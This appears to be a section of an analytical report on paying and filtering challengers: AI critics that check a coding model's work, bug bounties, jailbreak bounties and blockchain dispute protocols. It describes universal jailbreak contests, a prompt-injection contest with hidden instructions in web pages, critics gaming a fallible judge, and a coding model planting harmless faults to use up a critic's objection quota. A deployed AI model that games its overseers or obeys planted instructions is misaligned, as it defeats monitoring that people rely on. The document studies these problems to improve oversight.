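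Lee suggests holding the reward until all disputes over a claim have finished, or hiding challengers' decisions until everyone has committed. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, go further and argue for paying every valid challenger while destroying part of the deposit. They prove that if only one challenger can win and the proposer controls the order, no reward is large enough to protect honest challengers from a loss.

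Suppose ten challengers dispute a false claim at a cost of 5 each, and four of them secretly work for the proposer, who has put down a deposit of 100. If the system splits 60 of the deposit equally among the challengers and destroys the other 40, each challenger receives 6, which covers its costs. The four accomplices recover 24, so the proposer's side still loses 76. This payout applies only when the claim is false, so a system would still need planted errors, paid proofs or surprise tests to reward checking true claims.

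### When the challenger is a trained model

A critic that a laboratory trains and runs does not pay for its own computing, so it has no reason to save effort unless training rewards short answers or penalises long reasoning. The laboratory can also order it to read every trace. The critic does not make a new decision about whether to check each claim. Rewards shape its behaviour during training, and a bounty offered after the weights are fixed does not change them.

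Rare errors can still cause trouble in training, because a critic that seldom sees a wrong answer is seldom rewarded for finding one. In an extreme case in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, inspectors were very scarce and crime began below the level at which inspection is worthwhile, so the inspectors stopped inspecting and crime took over. Planting errors works well in AI training because a developer can keep the share of wrong answers as high as training requires. The sneaky prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained supplies its verifier with such errors.

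The assumption that a check always finds the error is false. Across the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, even the best critic approved 22% of the wrong answers. If a critic reads every claim but misses that many errors, a lie in the payment example earns the proposer an average of 0.22 × 1,000 − 0.78 × 100 = 142, so it would lie every time. To make lying unprofitable, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 282, or the critic would have to catch at least 91% of false claims.

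The games also assume a judge that never errs. If the judge is fallible, a critic can win by objecting to correct work, as the Gemini critics did in the study by Kenton and colleagues. If a successful objection earns 100 and a failed one loses 20, blind objections to correct work gain more than they lose on average once the judge upholds more than one in six of them, and a critic that always objects becomes a greater danger than one that never checks.

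Copies of the critic do not compete for a shared reward unless the developer makes them. But they may all miss the same error, so 12 copies can provide much less protection than 12 independent challengers. It is also harder to prove that a critic has checked the work. A provider that reruns a program can hash the exact result, but a critic that reads 1,024 steps and finds no error has no such result to hash. The laboratory can confirm from its logs that the critic processed every step, but not that it would have noticed the rounding error in step 700.

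The laboratory now faces the verifier's dilemma, because it pays for every check and most checks find nothing. In the two-player game, the loss from an undetected lie equals the proposer's gain, so the average loss per claim is always less than the cost of a check. But an AI system that gains little from a false claim could still do enormous damage, much of it to people outside the laboratory, so a laboratory that weighs the cost of checking only against its own losses will check too little.

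## Paying outside challengers through bounties and contracts

Outside challengers have to recover the cost of all their searches, including those that find nothing. A company can pay them in two main ways. It can offer a bounty and pay only for valid flaws, which leaves the challenger to bear the cost of failed searches. Or it can choose a challenger and pay for their time under a contract, in which case the company bears that cost.

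### The break-even reward

Suppose the company that runs the payment system wants outsiders to look for flaws like the rounding error in step 700. A thorough search costs $3,000 in labour and computing and has a 10% chance of finding one. A researcher breaks even when the reward multiplied by the chance of earning it equals the cost of the search, so the reward has to be $3,000/0.10, or $30,000.

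Ten searches at $3,000 each find one flaw on average, so a contract costs the company the same per flaw as a $30,000 bounty. But under a bounty the researcher pays for the searches, and has a 35% chance of finding nothing in ten and losing $30,000. A company that commissions searches all year can afford a run of failed searches more easily than a freelancer. Researchers who can't afford one won't start unless the bounty is above $30,000, which makes a bounty more expensive per flaw than a contract.

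Competition raises the break-even reward further. If ten researchers independently look for the same flaw and the company pays only the first to report it, each has a 6.5% chance of collecting, and the reward has to be about $46,000. Improving the system raises it more. If better engineering cuts the chance of success from 10% to 1%, a lone researcher needs a reward of $300,000 to break even. A company that hardens its system without raising its rewards should expect fewer people to look for flaws.

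Under a contract, the contractor earns its fee even if it hardly searches, the same problem that leads a challenger to skip checks in the two-player checking game. A bonus for finding a flaw fixes this only if it is large. Suppose the company pays $2,000 in advance and $10,000 for a flaw. A contractor that searches earns an average of $3,000 ($2,000 plus a tenth of $10,000), which only covers the cost of searching. A contractor that skips the search keeps the $2,000. The bonus has to reach $30,000, as much as the bounty, before searching is as profitable as skipping. Since the advance only persuades the contractor to sign, a company that offers a smaller bonus has to get the effort some other way, by reading the contractor's logs, working alongside it or refusing to renew.

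A third option is a grant, which funds proposed research before anyone knows whether it will lead to anything. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company had reviewed over a thousand applications to its cybersecurity grant programme in two years and funded 28 projects, fewer than 3% of the applications. Here, too, the company chooses its challengers.

### The Hacktron case

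On 25 July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a company that sells AI-assisted security testing, got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and could reach OpenAI's internal code through them. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they proved they had this access by using an employee's coding assistant to propose a change in OpenAI's main code repository. They chose this proof to avoid learning anything sensitive.

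The team reported the intrusion and published its account on 13 September. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the researchers used Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and that OpenAI responded promptly. The work reportedly cost under $3,000, and OpenAI paid $6,500.

On those figures, this search made a profit of at least $3,500, but searches like it would be profitable overall only if more than about 46% of them succeeded ($3,000/$6,500). If the $3,000 leaves out the researchers' time, three people working eight-hour days for three days at $50 an hour would add $3,600, and the search would have made a small loss. The team says it went from its first discovery to OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours, but that doesn't include any searching before the discovery.

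OpenAI's maximum reward at the time was $100,000, so the payment for access to employee accounts and internal code was 6.5% of that. Researchers have to decide whether to search for flaws before they know what the company will pay, so the typical payment matters more than the advertised maximum.

Hacktron gained more than the cash. It sells security testing, and national news coverage of a break-in at OpenAI is good advertising, which also gives the company a reason to stress how cheap the search was. On 6 November, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron, whose earlier search was uninvited, to test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). A freelancer who has no product to sell, or who can't publish because of a secrecy agreement, gets only the $6,500.

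### OpenAI's security rewards since 2023

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with a maximum of $20,000. Shortly after the launch, Fortune (2023) counted 14 accepted flaws with an average payout of $1,287.50, and most rewards were between $200 and $300. In March 2025 the company raised the maximum to $100,000 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, 2025) and announced a red-teaming partnership with the security firm SpecterOps.

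The next increase came in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000. The base reward for an exceptional critical flaw stayed at up to $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The table shows the minimum chance of success a $3,000 search needs for each amount to cover its cost.

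| OpenAI security reward | Amount | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average soon after the 2023 launch | $1,287.50 | None |
| Payment to the Hacktron team, 2026 | $6,500 | 46% |
| Maximum in 2023 | $20,000 | 15% |
| Maximum for a critical flaw in a core product, from November 2026 | $30,000 | 10% |
| Maximum base reward for an exceptional critical flaw, from March 2025 | $100,000 | 3% |
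| Maximum with bonuses, from November 2026 | $172,000 | 1.7% |

The average payout in 2023 was less than $3,000, so a search that cost $3,000 lost money even if it was certain to find a flaw. A bounty that small attracts people who find flaws by accident or in an afternoon. The new $30,000 maximum covers the cost of the search in the payment example, but only if OpenAI pays the full amount.

Pogorelec writes that the increase was meant to encourage independent researchers and does not mention the Hacktron break-in, although the timing suggests that the break-in led to it. OpenAI also promised to top up any reward it had granted in the 30 days before the announcement. The Hacktron team received its reward by mid-September, too early to qualify.

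OpenAI pays some of the bonuses for well-documented reports. A reliable demonstration of a flaw saves its engineers work, so the company is in effect paying the challenger to do part of the judge's job. Other bonuses come from a five-tier loyalty scheme that pays researchers more in higher tiers.

### What higher rewards bought at Google

The best evidence on whether higher rewards lead people to find more flaws is in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. The researchers, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July on, using records of 957 distinct flaws from 487 people. For comparison, they used two other Google bounty programmes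 whose rewards had not changed.

Reports of valid flaws rose by about 13 a month, or roughly 37%. Reports might have been growing even without the higher rewards, so Wang and colleagues also estimated whether the numbers jumped when rewards increased. For all flaws together, the estimated jump was 10 a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. For the most sensitive services, where rewards had risen most, there was a clearer jump of 2.3 a month. The comparison programmes showed no significant change in any type of flaw.

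They also calculated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google actually paid. A value of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws.

| Type of flaw | Flaws a month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
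| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For the most sensitive services, the estimate was 7.24, with an interval from 2.2 to 32. These intervals are wide because such flaws are rare. The response may be larger for difficult flaws because researchers were already finding most of the easy ones.

The higher reward also goes to people who would have reported their flaws for less, so each additional flaw costs more than the average reward. Google's monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, and it received 5.45 more of them a month, at about $17,100 for each additional flaw. For reports of exceptional quality, the figure is about $16,800. Both are well below the $30,000 in the payment example, and probably far below the cost of an attack on a service with billions of users.

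Most of the response came from a few people. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were very productive, and experienced researchers shifted towards the most valuable targets. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who look for flaws for income, from people who come across them while using Google's products. These users need enough money to make filing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward beyond that makes little difference. The new professionals may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those programmes lost some of what Google gained.

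If outside researchers responded to higher payments from OpenAI as they did to Google's for severe flaws, quadrupling payments would bring in about 70% more reports of such flaws, with a plausible range of 25% to 175%. This is a rough guide at best, because Google's data end in December 2024, before AI tools changed how people look for flaws.

### Bounties for defeating safeguards

When OpenAI started its security bounty in 2023, it excluded ways of getting around a model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's reason, that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." A programmer can correct a rounding rule, but a prompt that defeats a safeguard may have thousands of close variants. OpenAI also said investigating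 these problems takes a great deal of specialist research.

Laboratories have since made bounties work for such attacks by setting a fixed test. They write a list of forbidden questions and pay for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt or method that gets the model to answer all of them. The judge then has a clear standard, and challengers know in advance what will count.

Anthropic used ten such questions to test a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which filter what goes into a model and what comes out. It offered up to $15,000, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused many harmless requests, and refusing too much is an easy way to resist attack. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. In a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours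 on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000. That is about $15 per hour of all participants' time, though nearly all of them earned nothing. In May 2025, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a newer version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to answer all ten using several prompts would get $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. Researchers had three weeks to apply, and testing began on 16 September 2025. Only the first team collects the main prize, so an attempt that costs $3,000 is worth making for that prize only if the team has at least a 12% chance of succeeding before everyone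 else.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety risks in its products that do not count as security flaws. Examples include an AI agent that carries out harmful actions at scale. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reports a maximum reward of $7,500, while a security flaw could earn $100,000 at the time. A search for a safety problem that costs $3,000 therefore needs at least a 40% chance of success to break even. A professional who can do both has a strong reason to look for security flaws instead.

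Contests spread the prize money more widely. In October 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, started a contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. Contestants hid instructions in material such as web pages to see whether an AI agent would obey them if it came across them while doing a task. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

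A fixed prize fund caps what the sponsors spend, however many people enter. At $3,000 per search, $300,000 would cover 100 searches, but Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members. Most entrants must therefore be willing to work for little or nothing, and Gray Swan's experience suggests that fewer people will do so as the work gets harder. In its first contest, in September 2024, skilled contestants could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models are now more robust, and an attack on an agent takes more technical skill to set up. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The company has added beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing work to keep its community from shrinking.

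### AI agents as bounty hunters

AI agents could lower the cost of a search and therefore the break-even reward. If an agent did the $3,000 search for $300 with the same chance of success, a $3,000 bounty would be enough.

In 2025, AI agents were still poor at finding software flaws. For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. They tested eight agents on three tasks: finding a flaw without being told where it was, exploiting a flaw from a description, and repairing a flaw. A program checked each claimed discovery by running the agent's attack on the original software and on repaired versions. The attack counted if it worked on the original and failed on at least one repaired version, or if it visibly damaged the running system.

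With up to three attempts at each task, the best agent found flaws in 5 of the 40 finding tasks (12.5%). Another agent exploited 67.5% of flaws from a description, and two agents repaired 90%. Finding the flaw was the hard part, as it is for a critic reading the payment trace. The five discoveries had earned their original finders $3,720, so the agent would have made a profit only if its costs averaged less than $93 per task across all 40. Every system in the test had at least one flaw that somebody had already found, but in a real search there may be nothing to find.

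The Hacktron case, a little over a year later, can't be compared directly with the 12.5%, because it involved people as well as a model and one success doesn't show how often such searches fail. But the team found a route into one of the best-known AI companies, a much harder target than most of the software in BountyBench, for less than the price of many professional security tests.

Cheaper searching also helps the company that owns the system. Pogorelec describes an OpenAI team called Defense Factory, whose engineers use the company's own models to find flaws and test repairs. A company that can run the same search itself for $300 has little reason to pay a stranger $3,000 for the result. Outsiders are then worth paying mainly for ideas the company's own agents would not produce. An outsider who uses a different model, as the Hacktron team did, is more likely to have such ideas.

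### Access and monitoring

Besides money, challengers need access to suitable models. Comparing a protected model with an unprotected one helps them test a safeguard thoroughly, but laboratories rarely let the public use a model without safeguards. Gray Swan's public contests use only protected models. Its private contests sometimes use unprotected ones and are open only to vetted people who have signed a secrecy agreement. Gray Swan also requires a person to direct every AI agent a contestant uses, and bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. It watches for agents that might break out of the simulated environment.

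The best tools for finding flaws also come with conditions. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme that lets approved partners use the company's security models in their own products and services. The most capable tier includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse requests that could serve either attack or defence. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI closely monitors the organisations in this tier because GPT-5.6-Cyber is much better at malicious tasks than the company's standard model.

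Giving only approved firms access to models that refuse less often is a sensible precaution, but it divides challengers into two groups. Approved firms can search more cheaply than independent bounty hunters, whose models refuse more often. However, the approved firms are monitored by a laboratory whose products they may want to test.

### Legal risk and account bans

In many countries, breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime even if the intruder reports the flaw and takes nothing. Researchers therefore look for a safe harbour, a written promise that the company will not take legal action against anyone who follows its rules. OpenAI writes in its disclosure policy that it values hackers who act in good faith. That statement protects researchers less than a safe harbour would, because the company decides afterwards what counted as good faith. The Hacktron team chose a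 proof that avoided sensitive material, which shows how careful researchers have to be to avoid doing harm, even when the harm would demonstrate the flaw most convincingly.

Researchers who test safeguards also risk having the laboratory close their accounts before they finish. They have to send exactly the requests that its abuse monitoring is meant to stop, and monitoring staff can't easily tell a tester from someone who really wants the answer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called on AI companies to protect good-faith safety researchers from account suspensions and lawsuits. Bounties that admit people by application and invitation, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5, solve the problem only for those admitted, because the company knows who they are.

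### Secrecy

OpenAI required participants in the GPT-5 bounty to sign a secrecy agreement. The case for secrecy is strong when a successful entry is a working method for getting answers about biological weapons, because publishing the method would give it to the people the safeguards are supposed to stop. The case is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw.

*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) gives one researcher's side of such a case. OpenAI accepted Uzonyi's report at the highest priority, fixed the problem and paid him $2,000. By July 2026 it had not approved publication of the details because it was still analysing the problem after the fix. Until it did, Uzonyi could say only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award." Such a delay can be reasonable, since a repair may turn out to be incomplete, but it withholds the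 part of the reward that helped Hacktron most and leaves customers and other researchers unable to judge how serious the problem was.

### Depending on the company under test

In all these arrangements, the proposer has power over its challenger. In a bounty, the company decides which flaws qualify, how serious each is, what to pay within a wide range and when the finder may publish, so in effect it judges a dispute about its own system. Wang and colleagues describe the same practice at Google, where the published amounts are maximums and the company's reviewers set the final reward.

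A contract gives the company even more power, because it chooses the challenger and can decline to hire it again. A firm that depends on repeat business may hesitate to write a report that embarrasses its client. Gray Swan tests models for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which also sponsor its contest. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced a round of security testing with an outside firm, Cathedral, whose researchers will work with OpenAI's staff and use its models. They will see more than a bounty hunter could, but OpenAI provides their access and tools.

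Bounty hunters used to be freer to disagree with a company, since anyone could report one flaw and never deal with the company again. OpenAI's loyalty tiers change this a little, because a researcher in a high tier could now lose future bonuses by falling out with the company over a severity rating or publication date.

A company can reduce these conflicts without giving up control of its systems. It can let an outside arbiter settle disputes over severity, and promise that finders may publish after a fixed period unless the arbiter agrees to a delay. It can also use contracts and bounties for different work. Contracts suit searches that need confidential access or have a small chance of success, such as a full review of the payment system's rounding rules, because few freelancers could afford to do them at their own expense. A standing bounty suits any search the company did not think to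 commission, provided the usual payment, not just the maximum, covers the cost of a serious search.

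## Deposits, deadlines and filters for false challenges

The judge has to read every objection that challengers file. If filing is free, people have a reason to send objections that are almost certainly wrong, because they risk nothing and might win the reward. A filing charge reduces the number of these objections, but it also discourages people who have found a real error and either aren't sure of it or doubt that the judge will recognise it.

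### Bounties swamped by AI-written reports

By 2025, AI tools had made plausible reports of security flaws very easy to write. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 after a flood of worthless reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had written in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that ending rewards would put off some highly skilled researchers and might not stop people who sincerely believed their AI-written reports were helping.

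The junk reports did stop, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Developers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain more of the change than the end of curl's rewards does.

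Accurate reports can overwhelm a judge too. In one week of October, curl received about ten a day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026). The project then made reports of low and medium severity public, so anyone could help assess them. Over 90% of past submissions had been below high severity (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

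Larger companies had similar trouble. Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open (Ticong, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, 2026). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026).

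### Who still files when filing costs $50

Suppose the company that runs the payment system pays $500 for a valid report and requires a $50 deposit, which it returns only if the report is valid. Three challengers have each noticed something odd in the rounding code, and they estimate their chances of being right at 5%, 20% and 80%. A challenger with chance p of being right expects to gain 500p − 50(1 − p) dollars by filing, which is positive only if p is above 50/550, or about 9.1%.

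The judge may also mistakenly reject a valid report and keep the deposit. If that happens to a share r of valid reports, the chance of being paid falls from p to p(1 − r). The table shows each challenger's expected gain from filing.

| Challenger's chance of being right | No deposit | $50 deposit | Deposit, 30% of valid reports rejected | Deposit, 60% of valid reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
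| 5% | $25 | −$22.50 | −$30.75 | −$39 |
| 20% | $100 | $60 | $27 | −$6 |
| 80% | $400 | $390 | $258 | $126 |

With a reliable judge, the deposit deters only the 5% challenger. The 20% challenger gives up once the judge rejects more than about 55% of valid reports. If writing the report takes $30 worth of time, a rejection rate of 30% is enough to deter the 20% challenger.

Whether the deposit helps the company depends on how many reports its engineer can read. With 100 challengers of each kind, free filing brings 300 reports, of which 105 are valid. An engineer who has time for only 200 and picks them at random finds 70 valid ones. The deposit removes 100 reports, 5 of them valid, so the engineer can read the remaining 200 and find 100 valid ones. But an engineer who could have read all 300 misses 5 errors and saves 100 reviews. The company then loses money if each missed error costs it more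 than 20 reviews plus a $500 reward.

This assumes that challengers judge their own chances correctly. A deposit deters people who doubt their reports, but the sincere reporters Stenberg described were confident in theirs. Someone who is right 5% of the time but believes an AI tool's estimate of 80% will file and lose $22.50 on average. The deposit also works only if the judge rarely accepts invalid reports. If the judge accepts one invalid report in 20, a challenger who is right 5% of the time has nearly a 10% chance of collecting, and filing becomes profitable again on average.

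A $50 submission fee, which the company keeps whatever the outcome, deters almost the same people as a $50 deposit, since submitters break even if their chance of being accepted is 10%. The fee also takes $50 from people whose reports are valid. A deposit, however, gives the company an extra $50 for each valid report it rejects, on top of the $500 reward it avoids paying, so forfeited deposits should go to someone other than the judge.

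### Deposits, track records and working proof

In October 2025, the bounty platform Cantina gave companies the option to require deposits (*Changelog*, 2025). Its rules are gentler than those in the example. Cantina refunds a $100 deposit if the report is valid or out of scope, and keeps it if the report is "low-effort or AI-generated". A careful challenger with a 20% chance of being right therefore does not risk losing the deposit. But the judge has to decide whether the challenger made a real effort, as well as whether the report is right. At the stakes in the example, the deposit would deter the challenger with a 5% chance of being right only if Cantina classed more than about 53% of that person's invalid reports as low-effort.

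Treating AI authorship as a sign of low effort also looks outdated, since almost every report curl receives now involves AI and most are good. A fixed deposit does little to deter false reports when rewards are huge. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, has a bounty on Cantina that pays up to $15.5 million and requires a deposit. A $100 deposit would deter only people who put their chance of winning that sum below one in 155,000.

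Reputation limits need no money. Bugcrowd, another platform, introduced them in March 2026 after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. It now reviews any account that submits ten invalid reports in a row, and may suspend the account for 30 days if the reports came from unchecked automation. The rule separates our three challengers well. The chance that a challenger's first ten reports are all invalid is 60% for the 5% challenger, 11% for the 20% challenger and one in ten million for the 80% challenger.

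A track record is of little use if a banned person can open a new account. In May, Bugcrowd began checking the identity of everyone who submits to its managed bounties, and capped how many reports a low-performing account can have under review at once. Some of the accounts sending in weak reports belonged to security firms, which apparently did so to collect the reviewers' verdicts and train AI systems on them. Such a firm gains even from a rejection, so it might be willing to lose a deposit in exchange for an expert's verdict.

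GitHub, which hosts software projects, tightened its rules in the same month. *Raising the bar* asks for a working demonstration of the flaw and its harm. A report in a category the company has already ruled out can lower the sender's reputation score, and a minor finding that leads to a fix earns merchandise instead of cash. As with *RLAC*'s rule for critics, the judge can run a test instead of assessing an argument.

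Some true objections cannot meet this standard. The security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, and reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites this case and a rule at the software project Node.js that blocks people with no track record from submitting reports. A newcomer who finds a serious flaw there has to report it another way.

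### What a company loses with its challengers

Oyama and colleagues model what happens when such rules drive researchers away. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The company posts a reward, and researchers join until the expected gain from searching no longer covers the burden of taking part, which includes deposits, identity checks and time spent on demonstrations. Attackers never submit reports, so they bear none of this burden. The company's cost is

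cost = damage from flaws attackers find first + rewards paid + β × researchers' total search effort

where β is the cost of reviewing the reports that one unit of search effort produces. In the main example, a heavier burden cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9 and their total effort by 60%. The company pays fewer rewards and reviews fewer reports, but attackers win more often.

| β | Company's cost before | Company's cost after | Change |
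|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |

The rules become worthwhile when β exceeds about 0.21. That threshold rises with the damage an attack does, so the companies with the most to lose have the least reason to want the rules. The group finds fewer flaws in total, but a platform may not notice this harm because each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

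The numbers are illustrative, and the result changes if the company can adjust its reward freely. In the main example, such a company never gains from the rules, because it could reduce the number of researchers itself by paying less. The larger limitation is that the model leaves out junk reports, which the rules exist to reduce, so it probably makes the rules look worse than they are.

Oyama and colleagues also offer a test a company can run on its own records. The rules certainly helped if the savings on reviews and rewards exceed the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the damage one such flaw could do. For example, a company that saves $20,000 a month and receives two fewer of these reports has benefited if each flaw would have cost it less than $10,000. Above that figure the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not find the flaws that researchers missed.

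### An opponent with more money

A bounty hunter loses time or a deposit. In a dispute over a blockchain rollup, the opponent may try to make the honest party miss a deadline or run out of money, because a false result could let a thief take everything the rollup holds.

Deadlines are necessary because a dishonest party could otherwise stall forever by not replying. But a short deadline makes it easier to carry out a delay attack, in which the attacker keeps the honest party's replies from arriving in time. Major rollups allow about a week. Ethereum's users generally believe that nobody could block transactions for longer than that before the community stepped in and changed the chain.

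*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* examines a cheaper form of blocking, in which the attacker bribes whoever assembles each block of transactions to leave the honest party's out. Its figures come from BoLD, the dispute protocol of the rollup Arbitrum. Three of its four authors work at Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum. A week contains about T = 50,000 blocks, and the honest party needs to get at most about N = 60 transactions through. If it has a budget D, it can offer D/60 for each. The attacker has to match that offer in all but 59 of the 50,000 blocks, so it wins only if its own budget A satisfies

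A ≥ D × (T − N + 1)/N

The fraction is about 832, so against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what Arbitrum held, the honest party needs $12 million, or $200,000 per transaction. With a one-day deadline, it would need $84 million. Halving the number of moves would lower the $12 million to $6 million, so shortening the dispute helps the honest party much as extending the deadline does.

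The week-long requirement also falls to $5.6 million if 2% of block producers ignore bribes and include the transactions with the highest fees. If 20 producers could each add the honest party's transaction to a block, $600,000 would be enough, because the attacker would have to bribe all of them.

### How BoLD and Dave limit the honest party's costs

In a resource exhaustion attack, the attacker posts many false claims under different identities, and the honest party has to defeat them all. The dispute can last for months if the honest party fights them one after another, but it may run out of money or computing power if it fights them all at once.

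In BoLD, the honest side fights every false claim in parallel, and the dispute ends within one extra week. BoLD limits the number of false claims by requiring a large deposit for each claim. Honest participants can share the work because a claim commits to the history of the computation as well as its result. Anyone can defend such a claim, and an attacker who joins its defence cannot lose on purpose by misstating a step. The winners get their deposits back, but they need the money at the start. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) estimate in *Dave* that an attacker with about 6.5 times the honest side's funds could win. They developed a rival protocol at the company Cartesi, so their account of BoLD isn't neutral.

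Dave makes the false claims fight each other as well. With the recommended settings, it works as follows:

1. Everyone posts a claim and a deposit of 3 ether, Ethereum's currency.
2. The protocol sorts the claims into groups of four, and each claim plays a match against the other three. A match narrows the disagreement to one step, which the referee checks.
3. Every claim that fails to win its group receives a mark. In the next round, the protocol groups claims with similar numbers of marks.
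4. A claim drops out after 21 marks, and the last one left wins.

The marks let an honest claim survive several missed deadlines, while a false claim that keeps failing to reply is eventually eliminated. A match allows each side only about eight hours of delay beyond normal playing time, so an attacker could make the honest party miss a deadline by blocking its messages. Doing this 21 times would take 168 hours, the full week of blocking that the protocol assumes an attacker can manage.

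Nehab and colleagues compare the protocols under an attack that costs 3 million ether. PRT is Dave's predecessor, a knockout tournament.

| Protocol | Honest party's deposit | Honest party's expenses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ether | 7 ether | 5 weeks |
| PRT, single-level version | 1 ether | 1 ether | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, single-level version | 1,000 ether | 3,000 ether | 1 week |
| BoLD, three-level version | 3,600 ether | 461,539 ether | 1 week |

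Dave's costs and delays grow slowly as the number of false claims rises. A dispute takes 22 days with 16 false claims and 35 days with about a million, assuming the attacker blocks no messages. If the attacker uses its full week of blocking, Nehab and colleagues estimate that the dispute with about a million false claims would take about 50 days.

*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) protects an honest party when many false challengers dispute its true claim. The party faces a few challengers at first and then roughly twice as many each round, paying for the next disputes with the deposits it has just won. If it starts with one challenger, it can defeat 1,023 in ten rounds, and the money it needs at the start does not grow with the number of challengers.

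### When judge time is the scarce resource

These protocols protect the honest party's money but assume that the referee has plenty of time. If a million claims were split into groups of four, Dave's first round could produce 1.5 million matches. Ethereum can check them automatically, and the players pay the transaction fees. An engineer who needed a minute for each match would take 25,000 hours. An AI laboratory therefore has to limit objections before they reach the judge.

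In other ways, a laboratory has an easier task than a blockchain. It knows which critics are copies of the same model, so it needs no identity checks, and it controls the channel they use to send messages. The week-long deadline, the bribes and the multimillion-dollar budgets all arise from the use of blockchains. A laboratory's deadline only has to give the critic enough time to search. Giving each side a total time allowance, as a chess clock does, would let a critic spend hours on the whole trace and seconds on a simple reply.

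A model has no money to deposit, but a developer can give it a quota of objections. For example, the critic might be allowed three objections to each payment change, with the most serious first. This limits the engineer's work and makes the critic choose which objections to raise. A quota is useful even when every objection is true, because accurate but minor findings can take up a lot of review time, as the 45 reports to curl showed.

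A quota also lets the coding model exhaust the critic's objections. The model could leave three obvious but harmless faults in its trace, and a critic that objected to all three would have no objections left for step 700. Returning each objection the engineer upholds prevents this, much as Lerner and Futoransky's design reuses the deposits the honest party wins. The coding model should also lose reward for each fault, or it could still waste the engineer's time.

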